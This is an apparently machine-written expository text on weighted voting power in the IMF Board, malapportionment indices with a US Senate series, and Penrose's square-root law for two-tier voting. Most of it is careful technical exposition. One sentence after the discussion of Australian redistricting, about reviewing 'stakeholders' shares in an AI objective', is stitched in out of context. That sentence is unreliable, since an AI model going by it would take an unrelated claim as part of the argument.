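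The measures probably agree largely because the United States' gap is so large at most thresholds that it dominates every measure. The choice of measure could matter more in a body with several large members.

### Blocking, initiating and the power to act

At the 85 per cent threshold, the United States can block any proposal on its own, even though its voting power falls from 23.26 to 2.90 per cent, because the other 190 members together have only 83.51 per cent of the votes. No other country can do this alone. Without Japan, for example, the remaining members still have 93.86 per cent.

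The normalised index does not reveal this veto because it shows only how the members divide the swings. At 85 per cent, the United States has a swing in every winning coalition, the most any member can have. Its share is only 2.90 per cent because many other members have swings in the same coalitions. The average winning coalition has 34 or 35 members, including the United States, that it needs in order to win.

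Japan's share is almost the same as that of the United States because, when members vote by coin toss, coalitions that reach 85 per cent rarely have many votes to spare. More than 99 per cent of these coalitions would fail without Japan. The United States can stop a proposal that every other member supports, and Japan cannot. This is a large legal difference, but near-unanimous support is too rare under the coin model for it to affect the figures.

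Coleman's three measures, already calculated for the Council of 1958, separate what the normalised index combines. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, applied them to the IMF and the EU Council. If ω is the number of winning coalitions and ηᵢ is the number in which member i has a swing, they are:

- the body's power to act: ω / 2ⁿ
- member i's power to prevent action: ηᵢ / ω
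- member i's power to initiate action: ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − ω)

The absolute Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of the last two, which is their product divided by their average. A middling absolute index can therefore belong to a member that blocks and initiates about equally well, or to one that can block nearly everything and initiate much less. Applied to the United States, the measures give:

| | 50% threshold | 58% threshold | 85% threshold |
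|---|---|---|---|
| US share of power, normalised Banzhaf (%) | 23.26 | 16.93 | 2.90 |
| Board's power to act (%) | about 50 | 26.16 | under 0.1 |
| US power to prevent action (%) | about 75 | about 96 | 100 |
| US power to initiate action (%) | about 75 | about 34 | under 0.1 |

The first row and the Board's power to act at 50 and 58 per cent come from Petróczy. The American figures for preventing and initiating at those thresholds are estimates that assume the combined yes votes of the other 190 members follow a bell curve. The same approximation comes within about 0.1 percentage points of Petróczy's exact figures for the Board's power to act at 58 and 59 per cent. At 85 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its average, guarantees that fewer than one combination in 1,000 passes.

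As the threshold rises, the United States gains power to block decisions and loses power to initiate them, while its normalised index falls. At a threshold of 58 per cent, its share of power almost equals its share of votes, but about 96 per cent of winning coalitions would still fail without it. The near-equality means that each member's share of the swings is roughly proportional to its votes, not that the United States has only a sixth of the control over the Board's decisions.

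The same figures can be calculated for other members at the 85 per cent threshold, because the United States has a swing in every winning coalition. Dividing a member's share of power by the American share, 2.90 per cent, gives its power to prevent action, which is 89 per cent for Brazil and about 2 per cent for Tuvalu. Tuvalu's share of power is well above its share of votes, but withdrawing its vote would seldom defeat a winning coalition.

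### When power approaches weight

In some bodies the threshold makes little difference because power stays close to weight anyway. As a body grows, the ratio of two members' power tends to approach the ratio of their votes, a result known as Penrose's limit theorem. *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014) sets out the conditions under which Lindner and Machover proved it in 2004: new members keep joining, each member's share of the votes shrinks towards zero, and all the members with a given number of votes together keep a lasting share of the total. For the Banzhaf index, their proof also requires a 50 per cent threshold.

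Abraham Neyman had proved a related result for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1982. If the largest member's share is small enough and the threshold is not too close to 0 or 100 per cent, the absolute differences between power and weight add up to as little as one likes. His theorem does not state how small the largest share must be. Kurz therefore looked for explicit bounds of this form:

Σ|pᵢ − wᵢ| ≤ cΔ / min(q, 1 − q)

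Here pᵢ is member i's share of power, wᵢ its share of the votes, Δ the largest share of the votes, q the threshold and c a constant that depends on the index. For the nucleolus, the solution that Napel recommends for committees dividing money, c is 2. If the largest member has 1 per cent of the votes and the threshold is 50 per cent, the differences add up to at most 4 percentage points. For the IMF, the bound is 66 points at a 50 per cent threshold and 220 points at 85 per cent. The 220-point bound is uninformative because the differences between two sets of shares cannot add up to more than 200 points.

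A bound on the gap between weight and power has to include both the largest share and the threshold. Kurz shows that, for any threshold and any power index, some weights differ from power by at least 33 percentage points in total. At a simple majority, for example, shares of two thirds and one third produce the same game as shares of 100 per cent and zero. An index assigns only one set of power values to that game, so it cannot be close to both sets of shares. Requiring every share to be small is not enough, because a very low threshold lets many members with different weights win alone.

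He does not prove a bound of this kind for the Shapley–Shubik index, but conjectures that one holds with c equal to 5. To look for worst cases, he calculated the indices for every weighted game with up to nine members, including 993,061,482 games with exactly nine. For the Banzhaf index, he shows that no general limit theorem can hold when the threshold differs from 50 per cent. In his counterexample, half the members have two votes each and the other half have one, and the gap between power and weight never closes however many members join.

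An 85 per cent threshold illustrates the reason. In a very large body of this kind, a coalition that just reaches the threshold typically includes nine tenths of the two-vote members and three quarters of the one-vote members. Coalitions with exactly enough votes are about three times as common as coalitions with one vote to spare. A one-vote member has a swing only in coalitions with exactly enough votes, while a two-vote member has one in both kinds. The relative number of swings is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 1/3) = 1.2 for each two-vote member and 0.75 for each one-vote member. A two-vote member has only 1.6 times the power of a one-vote member, and the differences between power and weight still add up to about 10 percentage points.

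### A formula for the best threshold

In *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2006) found a threshold at which Banzhaf power matches weight in most bodies without a dominant member. They gave the 25 members of the European Union votes proportional to the square roots of their populations and plotted each state's ratio of power to weight against the threshold. All 25 curves crossed near a single point, at 62 per cent. With 27 members, the crossing point was 61.4 per cent, where Germany had 9.55 per cent of the votes and 9.54 per cent of the power. They repeated the exercise with random unions of different sizes, and the average best threshold fell from 66.0 per cent for ten members to 61.4 per cent for 26.

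A year later, *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2007) gave a formula and a heuristic proof, building on work by Feix and colleagues. If all members vote by coin toss, the share of the votes in favour averages one half, and its standard deviation is half the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A member has a swing when the others' votes in favour fall in a band just below the threshold, as wide as the member's own weight. If no member is large, the totals follow a bell curve, and the chance of landing in the band is the area under the curve over that band.

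This area is nearly proportional to the band's width wherever the curve is almost straight. A bell curve is straightest one standard deviation from its centre, where it changes from bending downwards to bending upwards. The best threshold is therefore approximately:

q* = ½(1 + √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

Petróczy compares her results with this formula, which she attributes to Ruff, and obtains 60.91 per cent for the IMF. However, she prints the sum of the weights under the square root instead of the sum of their squares. Since the weights add up to 1, the printed version would give a threshold of 100 per cent for every body. Ruff includes the squares, and credits Słomczyński and Życzkowski with the formula for square-root weights. The squares of the IMF members' shares add up to about 0.048, with a square root of about 0.218, which gives 60.9 per cent, so the misprint did not affect Petróczy's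 result. Boratyn and colleagues, who include Słomczyński and Życzkowski, mistakenly print the inverse of the sum of the squares instead of its square root. Their version would set the IMF's threshold at about 1,100 per cent.

The formula comes close to the exact answer of 58 or 59 per cent partly by luck. Its derivation requires every member's weight to be much smaller than the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is 0.218 for the IMF. The American weight is 0.165, and the United States alone contributes 57 per cent of the sum. A simpler version of the formula, ½(1 + 1/√n), uses only the number of members and gives 53.6 per cent, which is much further off. It treats the Fund as a body of 191 roughly equal members, but the Fund's votes are as concentrated as those of a body with about 21 equal members. For the IMF, the exact calculation is better evidence than either formula.

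A threshold that suits one set of weights may not suit another. Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculated that, with square-root weights, the best threshold for the European Union would have fallen from 64.4 per cent with 15 members in 1995 to 61.5 per cent with 27 in 2007. They advised against writing a specific threshold into the European Constitution, because it would need adjusting as membership changed. Likewise, if future quota reviews spread the IMF's votes more evenly, the best threshold will fall and gradually diverge from a fixed one.

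### What a better match costs

Raising the threshold to match power more closely to weight also makes decisions harder. *Efficiency of Fairness in Voting Systems* (Turnovec, 2009) treats this as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, meaning a body's ability to decide. In the IMF, about half of all possible coalitions can now pass an ordinary proposal, but only 26 per cent could at a 58 per cent threshold and 23 per cent at 59 per cent. These figures assume that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Real members may agree more often, but a higher threshold would still make proposals harder to pass.

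A large body loses far more of its power to act when it keeps a high fixed threshold. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) proves that, for equal members and any fixed threshold above 50 per cent, the power to act falls towards zero extremely fast as the body grows. With an 85 per cent threshold, about one combination of votes in 780 passes in a body of 20 equal members, and about one in four trillion in a body of 100. Under the formula for the best threshold, by contrast, the threshold falls as the body grows. It always lies one standard deviation above the average, so the power to act stays close to 16 per cent.

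One standard of fairness also favours a simple majority. Felsenthal and Machover proposed judging two-stage systems, in which citizens choose delegates who then vote, by how far decisions depart from what most citizens want. If a decision goes against the majority, its majority deficit is the number of people on the losing side minus the number on the winning side, and otherwise it is zero. Ruff reports their proof that, for given weights, the average deficit is smallest when the threshold is just above half. A body that values this kind of majority rule should therefore accept some mismatch between power and weight.

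Petróczy recommends that negotiators consider the threshold along with the votes. This seems right, since the IMF could correct most of the mismatch for ordinary decisions without reopening quotas. Her threshold of 58 or 59 per cent suits only those who think swings should follow votes and would accept a Board that passes about half as many proposals under the coin model.

### Losing votes and gaining power

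Redistributing votes can also separate power from weight, even when the threshold stays the same. Suppose members A, B and C change their votes from 50, 49 and 1 to 45, 45 and 10, and still require 51 to pass a proposal. B loses four votes, but its share of the power rises from 20 per cent to a third, and its absolute Banzhaf index rises from 25 to 50 per cent. B gains power because it could previously win only with A's support and can now also win with C's.

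Researchers call it the paradox of redistribution when a member loses voting weight but gains voting power. Petróczy credits Fischer and Schotter with proving in 1978 that, in a weighted voting system with at least seven members, any initial distribution of votes can be changed in a way that produces this paradox. The proof does not show how often real reforms do so.

In a 1980 study, Dreyer and Schotter looked for the paradox in the Second Amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement, the treaty that governs the Fund. They found that the proposed change reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their power on the Banzhaf index.

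The present figures suggest that a small country could lose votes in a reform and still gain power. At a 50 per cent threshold, the United States has a larger share of the power than of the votes, and the other members together have a smaller one. If the US share of the votes fell by two percentage points, the bell-curve approximation suggests that the other members' combined share of power would rise from 77 to roughly 81 per cent, while their combined share of the votes would rise only from 83.5 to 85.5 per cent. Each vote outside the United States would then carry 3 or 4 per cent more power, which would more than offset a 2 per cent cut in a small country's own votes.

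## Measuring seats against population

Legislators usually have one vote each, so the gap between votes and population in a legislature depends on how many seats each district has. Malapportionment is a mismatch between districts' shares of the seats and their shares of the population. People can disagree about how large it is even when they look at the same districts. Schubert and Press (1964) point out in *Measuring Malapportionment* that Justices Clark and Harlan disagreed in *Baker v. Carr* about the facts of malapportionment in Tennessee as well as the law. The usual indices all measure how far seats are from being proportional to population, but they don't show whether seats should be proportional.

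### The main indices

Let pᵢ be district i's share of the population and sᵢ its share of the seats. Political scientists most often use MAL, which Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, adapted from an index that Loosemore and Hanby had devised in 1971 to compare parties' seats with their votes:

MAL = ½ Σ |sᵢ − pᵢ|

A MAL of 0.10 means that 10 per cent of the seats belong to districts that would not have them if seats were proportional to population.

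Lawyers and journalists prefer the largest-to-smallest ratio, which divides the number of people per seat in the worst-represented district by the same figure for the best-represented one. It is easy to explain, but it ignores every district in between.

The Gallagher index, which also began as a measure of how fairly parties are represented, is the Euclidean distance divided by √2:

Gallagher = √(½ Σ (sᵢ − pᵢ)²)

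The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income inequality. De Mouzon, Laurent and Le Breton (2022), in *"One Man, One Vote" Part 2*, explain how to carry its basis, the Lorenz curve, over to seats. List the districts from the worst represented to the best, and plot their cumulative share of the seats against their cumulative share of the population. If all districts have the same number of people per seat, the result is a straight diagonal. Otherwise the curve sags below it, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area between the two. If Lᵢ is the cumulative share of the seats after district i, then:

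Gini = 1 − Σ pᵢ(Lᵢ₋₁ + Lᵢ)

The Dauer–Kelsay index, which Manning Dauer and Robert Kelsay introduced in 1955, is the smallest share of the population that can elect a majority of the chamber. The calculation adds up district populations, starting with the best-represented districts, until those districts hold more than half the seats. A lower figure means worse malapportionment. Moran (2022), in *Engineered Majorities*, adds the reverse measure, the smallest share of the seats that a majority of the population can end up with.

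The last group of measures comes from information theory. Kamahara, Wada and Kasuya (2021), in *Malapportionment in Space and Time*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of population from seats:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / sᵢ)

D is zero when every district's share of seats equals its share of population, and it depends on the ratio of the two shares as well as the difference between them. Charman (2017), in *The Census and the Second Law*, proposes apportioning the US House of Representatives by minimising the reverse divergence, Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ), known to economists as the Theil index. The two measures usually give similar values, but a district with no seats makes D infinite, while its term in the Theil index is zero. If Washington, D.C., which has no senators, counted as a district of the US Senate, D would be infinite, although the city has only 0.2 per cent of the country's population and would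 barely change MAL.

### Three districts with fixed seats

Suppose three districts have one seat each, and their shares of the population change from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 60, 25 and 15 per cent. The first two columns of figures show the effect on each index, and the other two show variations on those populations.

| Population shares (%) | 50, 30, 20 | 60, 25, 15 | 60, 20, 20 | 45, 37, 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
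| MAL | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.153 |
| Largest-to-smallest ratio | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Gallagher | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.139 |
| Gini | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.180 |
| Dauer–Kelsay (%) | 50 | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.069 | 0.161 | 0.148 | 0.063 |

For the first population, MAL is half of 16.7 + 3.3 + 13.3 percentage points, or 0.167. After the shift it is half of 26.7 + 8.3 + 18.3, or 0.267. All six indices change, but MAL and the ratio rise by 60 per cent while the divergence more than doubles. Percentage changes in different indices are therefore not comparable.

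If people then move from the second district to the third until each has 20 per cent, MAL stays at 0.267, while the ratio, the Gini coefficient and the divergence all fall. MAL does not change because both districts have less than a third of the population throughout, so the second district's surplus of seats grows by exactly as much as the third's shrinks. The ratio can also stay the same while the other five indices improve. When the populations go from 50, 30 and 20 to 45, 37 and 18 per cent, it stays at 2.5 because the largest district is still two and a half times the size of the smallest.

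Changes in seats can have the same effect. Kamahara and colleagues take four states with 1,000, 4,000, 15,000 and 80,000 people and six seats between them. The smallest and largest states always have one seat each. As the 4,000-person state goes from three seats to two to one, and the 15,000-person state from one to two to three, MAL stays at 0.633 and the ratio at 80, but the divergence falls from 1.110 to 1.022 to 0.989. Economists require any measure of inequality to fall when something passes from the better off to the worse off without reversing their positions. The divergence meets this requirement, known as the Pigou–Dalton condition, but MAL does not.

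A reform aimed at one index can make another worse. Japan's Supreme Court objected to the ratio between the largest and smallest districts of the lower house, which stood at 4.4 in 1983. A reform then reduced the ratio to 2.92 for the 1986 election, but MAL rose slightly over the same period, from 0.158 to 0.164.

Lorenz curves show when the choice of index matters. If one curve lies closer to the diagonal than another at every point, every index that obeys the Pigou–Dalton condition ranks the two cases in the same order, but if the curves cross, the indices can disagree. De Mouzon and colleagues found that the curves gave an almost complete ranking in the 2010 Electoral College and French parliamentary and local elections.

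The Dauer–Kelsay index measures how districts combine into majorities as well as how evenly seats are spread. With three equal districts, any majority needs two of them, so perfect apportionment gives 67 per cent rather than a figure just over 50. Moran puts the figure for Bosnia and Herzegovina's upper house at 64 per cent because the Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs each elect a third of the seats and no single group can elect a majority.

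### Malapportionment across countries

Samuels and Snyder calculated MAL for the lower chambers of 78 countries and the upper chambers of 25. They used one election per country, held between 1986 and 1999, and tested which features of a country were associated with a high score. They needed a special procedure for countries that elect some members from districts and others from a wider area. In Germany, for example, the seats elected from the wider area lowered MAL from 6 to 3 per cent.

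A country with a single nationwide district has no malapportionment. *Malapportionment and the Judiciary* (Kasuya 2022) names Israel, Namibia, the Netherlands and Sierra Leone as countries of this kind. Its chart, which is based on Samuels and Snyder's scores with a few corrections, shows the most malapportionment in Tanzania, Ecuador, Kenya, Ghana and Zambia, and little in the US House of Representatives.

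Upper chambers are usually much more malapportioned than lower ones because many represent regions rather than people. *Distorted Democracies* (Beramendi, Boix and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to newer elections and reports an average MAL of 0.06 for lower houses in 65 countries and 0.26 for upper houses in 13. Moran covers 49 upper chambers and ranks the US Senate ninth, with 36 per cent of its seats malapportioned. Colombia, Paraguay, the Philippines and Uruguay score zero because each elects its senate from a single national constituency.

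Rankings depend on the index here too. Moran finds that Algeria, Cameroon and Kazakhstan have very large inequalities between their most extreme districts but lower average inequality, while Haiti and the Republic of the Congo have the opposite pattern. The average seems to matter more for who can form a majority, because in the latter two countries a small part of the population can elect most of the chamber. Moran also measures the reverse, the smallest share of seats that a majority of the population can end up with. This share is lowest in Indonesia's upper house, at 12 per cent.

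Samuels and Snyder found higher MAL in lower chambers with single-member districts. In upper chambers, MAL correlated with federalism and country size. African and especially Latin American countries tended to score high. Later work has weakened some of these results. Kasuya reports that the Latin American effect disappeared when Horiuchi controlled for economic inequality in 2004. In her own tests, the effect of single-member districts was no longer significant once she controlled for judicial independence. She argues that politicians are more likely to correct malapportionment when they expect judges to enforce equal representation.

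One election per country also cannot show what happens when a country changes its system. Kamahara and colleagues assembled 440 lower-house elections in 112 countries between 1925 and 2017. They found that districts within Japan's prefectures became more equal after the country introduced single-member districts in 1996, the reverse of what the comparison between countries would suggest. However, their data include only one election for 44 of the countries. Across the elections they could compare, MAL and the divergence were strongly correlated, but neither was correlated with the largest-to-smallest ratio.

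A high MAL does not show which side benefits. Earlier studies mostly found that malapportionment favoured conservatives, because rural districts tended to have too many seats. Beramendi and colleagues find that over-represented districts had more left-wing voters in almost half of the legislatures they examined. They also estimate that, in more than half of the lower-house cases, malapportionment accounted for only about a tenth of the difference between voters' and legislators' economic positions.

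### Separating population change from reallocation

Many countries distribute seats in two stages. They first apportion seats among states or provinces, and then draw districts within each one. Kamahara and colleagues chose the divergence mainly because it splits exactly into a part for each stage. If Pⱼ and Sⱼ are state j's shares of the population and the seats, and Dⱼ is the divergence among the districts inside it, then:

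D = Σ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Sⱼ) + Σ Pⱼ Dⱼ

Suppose a country has two states with two single-seat districts each. One state has 60 per cent of the country's population, with 40 per cent in one district and 20 per cent in the other. The second state has the remaining 40 per cent, divided equally between its districts. The divergence for the whole country is 0.054, of which 0.020 comes from giving both states the same number of seats and 0.034 from the unequal districts in the larger state. MAL does not split this way, because its two stages, with the same weights, contribute 0.10 each and add up to 0.20, while MAL for the whole country is 0.15.

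When Kamahara and colleagues applied this to the US House, they found that nearly all of the improvement during the "reapportionment revolution" of the 1960s came from redrawing districts within states. Seats were already divided among the states roughly in proportion to population.

Their second split compares two elections. Leaving districts within states aside, the change in the divergence is:

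ΔD = Σ P̄ⱼ Δln(Pⱼ / Sⱼ) + Σ āⱼ ΔPⱼ

Here Δ is the change between the two elections, P̄ⱼ is state j's average population share across them, and āⱼ is the average of ln(Pⱼ / Sⱼ), which measures how under-represented the state is. The first sum is called political and the second demographic. Two similar terms cover districts within states.

In the three-district example, populations move from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 60, 25 and 15 while the seats stay equal. The divergence rises by 0.092, with a demographic sum of 0.0922 and a political sum of −0.0002. Suppose instead that the chamber has 12 seats, four for each district, and that legislators change the allocation to six, three and three over the same period. The divergence then falls from 0.069 to 0.033. Population change adds 0.058 and reallocation subtracts 0.094. The demographic figure is lower than in the first case because the formula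 averages the old and new allocations, and the largest district's growth adds less to the divergence under the new one.

The example suggests that the political sum does not capture politicians' failure to respond to migration, although Kamahara and colleagues say it does. The sum contains population shares as well as seats, but changes in those shares almost cancel out across the states. When no seats move, the sum therefore stays close to zero and the drift is counted under demography. This makes the formula well suited to measuring drift under fixed seats, but it cannot distinguish a legislature that deliberately avoided a reallocation from one that had none due.

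India avoided readjusting its electoral boundaries between 1977 and 2004, and its divergence rose as expected. In Canada, where commissions redraw districts regularly, divergence rises and falls. The split for Japan shows that migration between prefectures and unequal districting within them caused most of the deterioration, while reapportionments repeatedly reduced it. The two stages can also work against each other, as in 1967, when Japan's reapportionment made representation more equal among prefectures while districts within them became slightly less equal.

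### The US Senate from 1790 to 2024

The Senate is a simple case because every state has two seats and elects its senators statewide, not by district. The following series uses US Census Bureau figures for residents of the states and counts enslaved people in full in 1790. The last row uses the Bureau's estimates for July 2024.

| Year | States | MAL | Largest-to-smallest ratio | Dauer–Kelsay (%) | Divergence | Gallagher |
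|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 13 | 0.270 | 14 | 26.9 | 0.227 | 0.136 |
| 1900 | 45 | 0.333 | 172 | 18.4 | 0.374 | 0.098 |
| 1960 | 50 | 0.366 | 74 | 17.2 | 0.437 | 0.104 |
| 2020 | 50 | 0.364 | 69 | 17.6 | 0.450 | 0.111 |
| 2024 | 50 | 0.365 | 67 | 17.5 | 0.451 | 0.111 |

Most of the increase in MAL happened before 1960, and part of it came from new states rather than from population change. When Vermont and Kentucky joined in 1791 and 1792, MAL rose from 0.270 to 0.296 on the same census figures. Between 1900 and 1960 it rose by 0.033. If the Senate had still had only the 45 states of 1900, its MAL in 1960 would have been 0.352. Population change among those states therefore accounts for about 0.019 of the increase, and the admission of Oklahoma, New Mexico, Arizona, Alaska and Hawaii for about 0.014.

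No state has joined since 1960, so every change in the series comes from population. MAL has hardly changed, although states with rising shares of the population gained almost 19 percentage points between 1960 and 2024 at the expense of the others. New York's share fell from 9.4 to 5.9 per cent, while Florida's rose from 2.8 to 6.9 and Texas's from 5.4 to 9.2. All three states had more than a fiftieth of the population at both dates, so in MAL the growing shortfall of seats in Florida and Texas offsets the shrinking one in New York. Arizona went from having too many senators for its population to having slightly too few.

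The divergence and the Gallagher index did rise between 1960 and 2020. The Lorenz curves for the two years cross, so the indices can disagree. The four largest states' share of the population rose from 30 per cent in 1960 to 33 per cent in 2020, while the share of the 16 largest fell slightly, from 68.6 to 68.3 per cent. In *Legal, Political Science, and Economics Approaches to Measuring Malapportionment*, Cervas and Grofman (2020) compared measures for American institutions from 1790 to 2010 and likewise found that the choice of measure could dramatically affect some conclusions.

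De la Torre Dwyer, in *Senate Inequality Beyond Framers' Frame of Reference*, calculates a Gini coefficient of 0.342 for 1790 and 0.506 for 2015. The census figures for 1960 also give 0.506, so comparing only the first and last dates can wrongly suggest that equality declined steadily. *Senate Democracy* (2018) predicts that malapportionment will only get worse as the most populous states grow. That may prove right, but the average gap has not followed this pattern over the past six decades, and California's share of the population fell between 2020 and 2024.

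The ratio and the Gallagher index need particular care. The ratio reached 172 in 1900 because Nevada had only 42,335 residents, so it provides little information about the other 44 states. The Gallagher index was higher in 1790 than at any later date in the table, even though MAL and the divergence were at their lowest. With only 13 states, each state's share of the total was large, and so were the gaps between seat and population shares. Dividing a country into more units makes the squared gaps smaller even if representation becomes less equal. The index is therefore a poor choice for any series in which the number of members changes.

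### Residents, citizens or voters

All the indices require a decision about whom to count. Samuels and Snyder mainly used total population because most countries draw districts from a census. Kamahara and colleagues prefer the number of eligible voters, because countries with the same population can have electorates of different sizes.

Suppose three districts each have one seat and 100 residents, but have 50, 70 and 80 eligible voters because their numbers of children and non-citizens differ. MAL is zero when measured by residents and 0.083 when measured by eligible voters. Equalising the electorates would move seats away from areas with many children and immigrants, while equalising residents gives each voter in those areas more weight. Choosing between the two is a judgement about whether representatives should serve everyone who lives in a district or only those who can vote. In *Evenwel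 v. Abbott* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that states may draw their own legislative districts by total population, but did not decide whether they may use eligible voters instead.

Registered voters are the easiest group to count because election authorities publish the figures, but the number registered can change for reasons unrelated to population. A registration drive in one city would alter the index even if nobody moved or became eligible. Kamahara and colleagues acknowledge that registration systems may explain some of the differences between countries in their data. They argue that comparisons over time within one country are safer because its system seldom changes.

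The ratio between two states' populations depends on who is counted. In 1790 Virginia, without Kentucky, had 12.7 times as many residents as Delaware. Counting three fifths of enslaved people, as the Constitution did when apportioning the House, lowers the ratio to 11.4, close to the factor of eleven that *Senate Democracy* gives for the founding period. A series that changes its population base partway through would therefore show a shift that had not occurred.

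### How far a district may depart from the average

When a statute or court sets a legal limit on an index, it usually limits each district's deviation from the average number of people per seat. The Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters, which the Council of Europe's Venice Commission adopted in 2002, recommends a maximum of 10 per cent and allows deviations above 15 per cent only in special circumstances. The United Kingdom allows deviations of up to 5 per cent from the average registered electorate, except in a few protected constituencies.

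A limit on each district's deviation also limits the indices for the whole chamber. If no single-member district deviates from the average population by more than a fraction t, the largest-to-smallest ratio cannot exceed (1 + t)/(1 − t). MAL cannot exceed t/2, which it reaches when half the districts are at the upper limit and half at the lower one.

| Permitted deviation (%) | Highest possible ratio | Highest possible MAL |
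|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 1.35 | 0.075 |
| 25 | 1.67 | 0.125 |

American courts measure the difference in population between the largest and smallest districts as a percentage of the ideal district size. Moran calls this the maximum population deviation. For state legislatures, the Supreme Court generally treats a deviation below 10 per cent as minor (*Brown v. Thomson*, 1983). It is far stricter about congressional districts within a state. In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), it rejected a New Jersey plan with a deviation of less than 1 per cent because the state had not justified the differences.

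The strict limits on the populations of congressional districts apply only within each state, and a state cannot have a fraction of a seat, so large gaps remain between states. After the 2020 census, Delaware had one representative for about 990,000 people, while Montana had one for every 542,000 or so.

Some limits apply only when authorities draw a new map, so district populations can become more unequal until the next scheduled review. Others force a review when the deviation becomes too large. German law says that a constituency's population should not deviate from the average by more than 15 per cent and requires new boundaries once the deviation passes 25 per cent. Australia must redraw a state's federal districts if more than a third of them deviate by over 10 per cent for more than two months, if the state's number of seats changes, or if seven years have passed since the last review.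 A similar limit could trigger a review of stakeholders' shares in an AI objective.

In Germany, a single fast-growing district can force a change while the rest of the map stays balanced, whereas Australia's one-third rule is not triggered until many other districts have also drifted. A wider band lets a map last longer. A district whose population grows 1 per cent a year faster than the average takes about five years to pass a 5 per cent limit, ten years to pass a 10 per cent limit and 22 years to pass a 25 per cent limit. A narrow band keeps seats closer to population, but it changes voters' districts more often and gives whoever draws the boundaries more opportunities to manipulate them.

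## What voting weight a larger population should have

When each country votes as a block, weights in proportion to population do not necessarily give citizens of different countries equal influence. A district with ten seats can elect ten legislators who disagree, but each country in the Council of the European Union has one delegate, who must cast the country's whole weight for or against a proposal. In this system, which theorists call two-tier voting, citizens choose a government or a delegate, and the delegates then vote in blocks. The US Electoral College is nearly the same, because almost every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state.

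### Penrose's square-root law

Penrose's argument concerns the chance that a single citizen decides the final outcome. For this to happen, the citizen's vote must decide how the country votes, and the country's block must decide the result in the assembly. If all citizens vote by independent coin tosses and each delegate follows the national majority, a citizen's power is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

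Take a country with N = 2j + 1 voters. One citizen's vote is decisive if the other 2j voters split evenly. They can vote in 2²ʲ equally likely ways, and (2j)!/(j!)² of these are even splits, so the chance is:

P = (2j)! / ((j!)² × 2²ʲ)

With five voters, six of the 16 combinations of the other four are even splits, and P is 37.5 per cent. For larger numbers, Stirling's approximation, j! ≈ √(2πj)(j/e)ʲ, reduces the expression to 1/√(πj), which is almost the same as:

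P ≈ √(2/(πN))

Even with 101 voters, the approximation puts a voter's chance of deciding the outcome at 7.94 per cent, close to the exact 7.96 per cent. This chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so a citizen of a country with nine times the population has about a third of the chance of deciding the national vote.

The second probability is the delegation's absolute Banzhaf index, ψ. A citizen's power is ψ × √(2/(πN)), so citizens of every country have equal power only if ψ is proportional to the square root of N. The table applies this to three countries, with a citizen's power in the smallest set to 1.

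| Population | 1 million | 4 million | 9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deciding the national vote | 1 in 1,253 | 1 in 2,507 | 1 in 3,760 |
| Citizen's power if delegations have equal power | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Citizen's power if delegations' power follows the square root | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Citizen's power if delegations' power follows population | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The law sets each delegation's power, not its number of votes. If the three countries have 1, 2 and 3 votes and need 4 to pass a proposal, the largest has 60 per cent of the swings and the others have 20 per cent each. No other threshold produces power in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. Unions with more countries can come much closer. With three countries of each size, the same votes per country and a threshold of 13 out of 18, each small country has 18 swings, each medium one 36 and each large one 54, exactly the required ratio.

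Kirsch reaches the same law from a different starting point in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*. He looks for the weights that bring the council's tally as close as possible to a popular vote across the whole union. If opinions in different countries are independent, the best weight for a country is proportional to its expected margin, the average number of citizens by which its majority outnumbers its minority. If each citizen votes by coin toss, the expected margin is about 800 people in a country of 1 million and 2,400 in a country of 9 million.

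The coin model is a strong assumption because it implies very narrow margins. In a country of a million voters, the standard deviation of the yes vote would be 0.05 percentage points, so nearly every national vote would end with between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent in favour.

### When people in the same country tend to agree

Kirsch also considers a "common belief", such as a shared religion or ideology, that shifts every citizen's chance of voting yes in the same direction. If a country's average support for a proposal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 per cent, as in Straffin's model of the Shapley–Shubik index, the expected margin is about half the population. That is 500,000 people in the smallest of the three countries and 4.5 million in the largest, so the best weights are proportional to population. If the common belief weakens as countries grow, the best weights can be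 proportional to any power of population between 1/2 (the square root) and 1. In another of Kirsch's models, citizens tend to side with the majority around them. The best weights are then proportional to the square root of population if this tendency is weak, and to population itself if it exceeds a critical strength.

Many decisions involve choosing a point on a scale, such as a tax rate. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2017) models such decisions. In the model, each delegate takes the position of their country's median citizen, and the assembly adopts the position of the weighted median delegate. A citizen of a country with N people has a 1/N chance of being its median, so citizens have equal influence only if each delegate's chance of being pivotal is proportional to their country's population.

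Giving countries influence in proportion to their populations does not always require proportional voting weights. If all citizens' opinions are independent, the median opinion varies less in a large country than in a small one and usually lies near the centre, where the assembly's decision also tends to fall. Each vote held by a country of 9 million is then about three times as likely to be pivotal as a vote held by a country of 1 million. The larger country therefore needs only about three times as many votes to have nine times the influence, so weights should again follow the square root of population.

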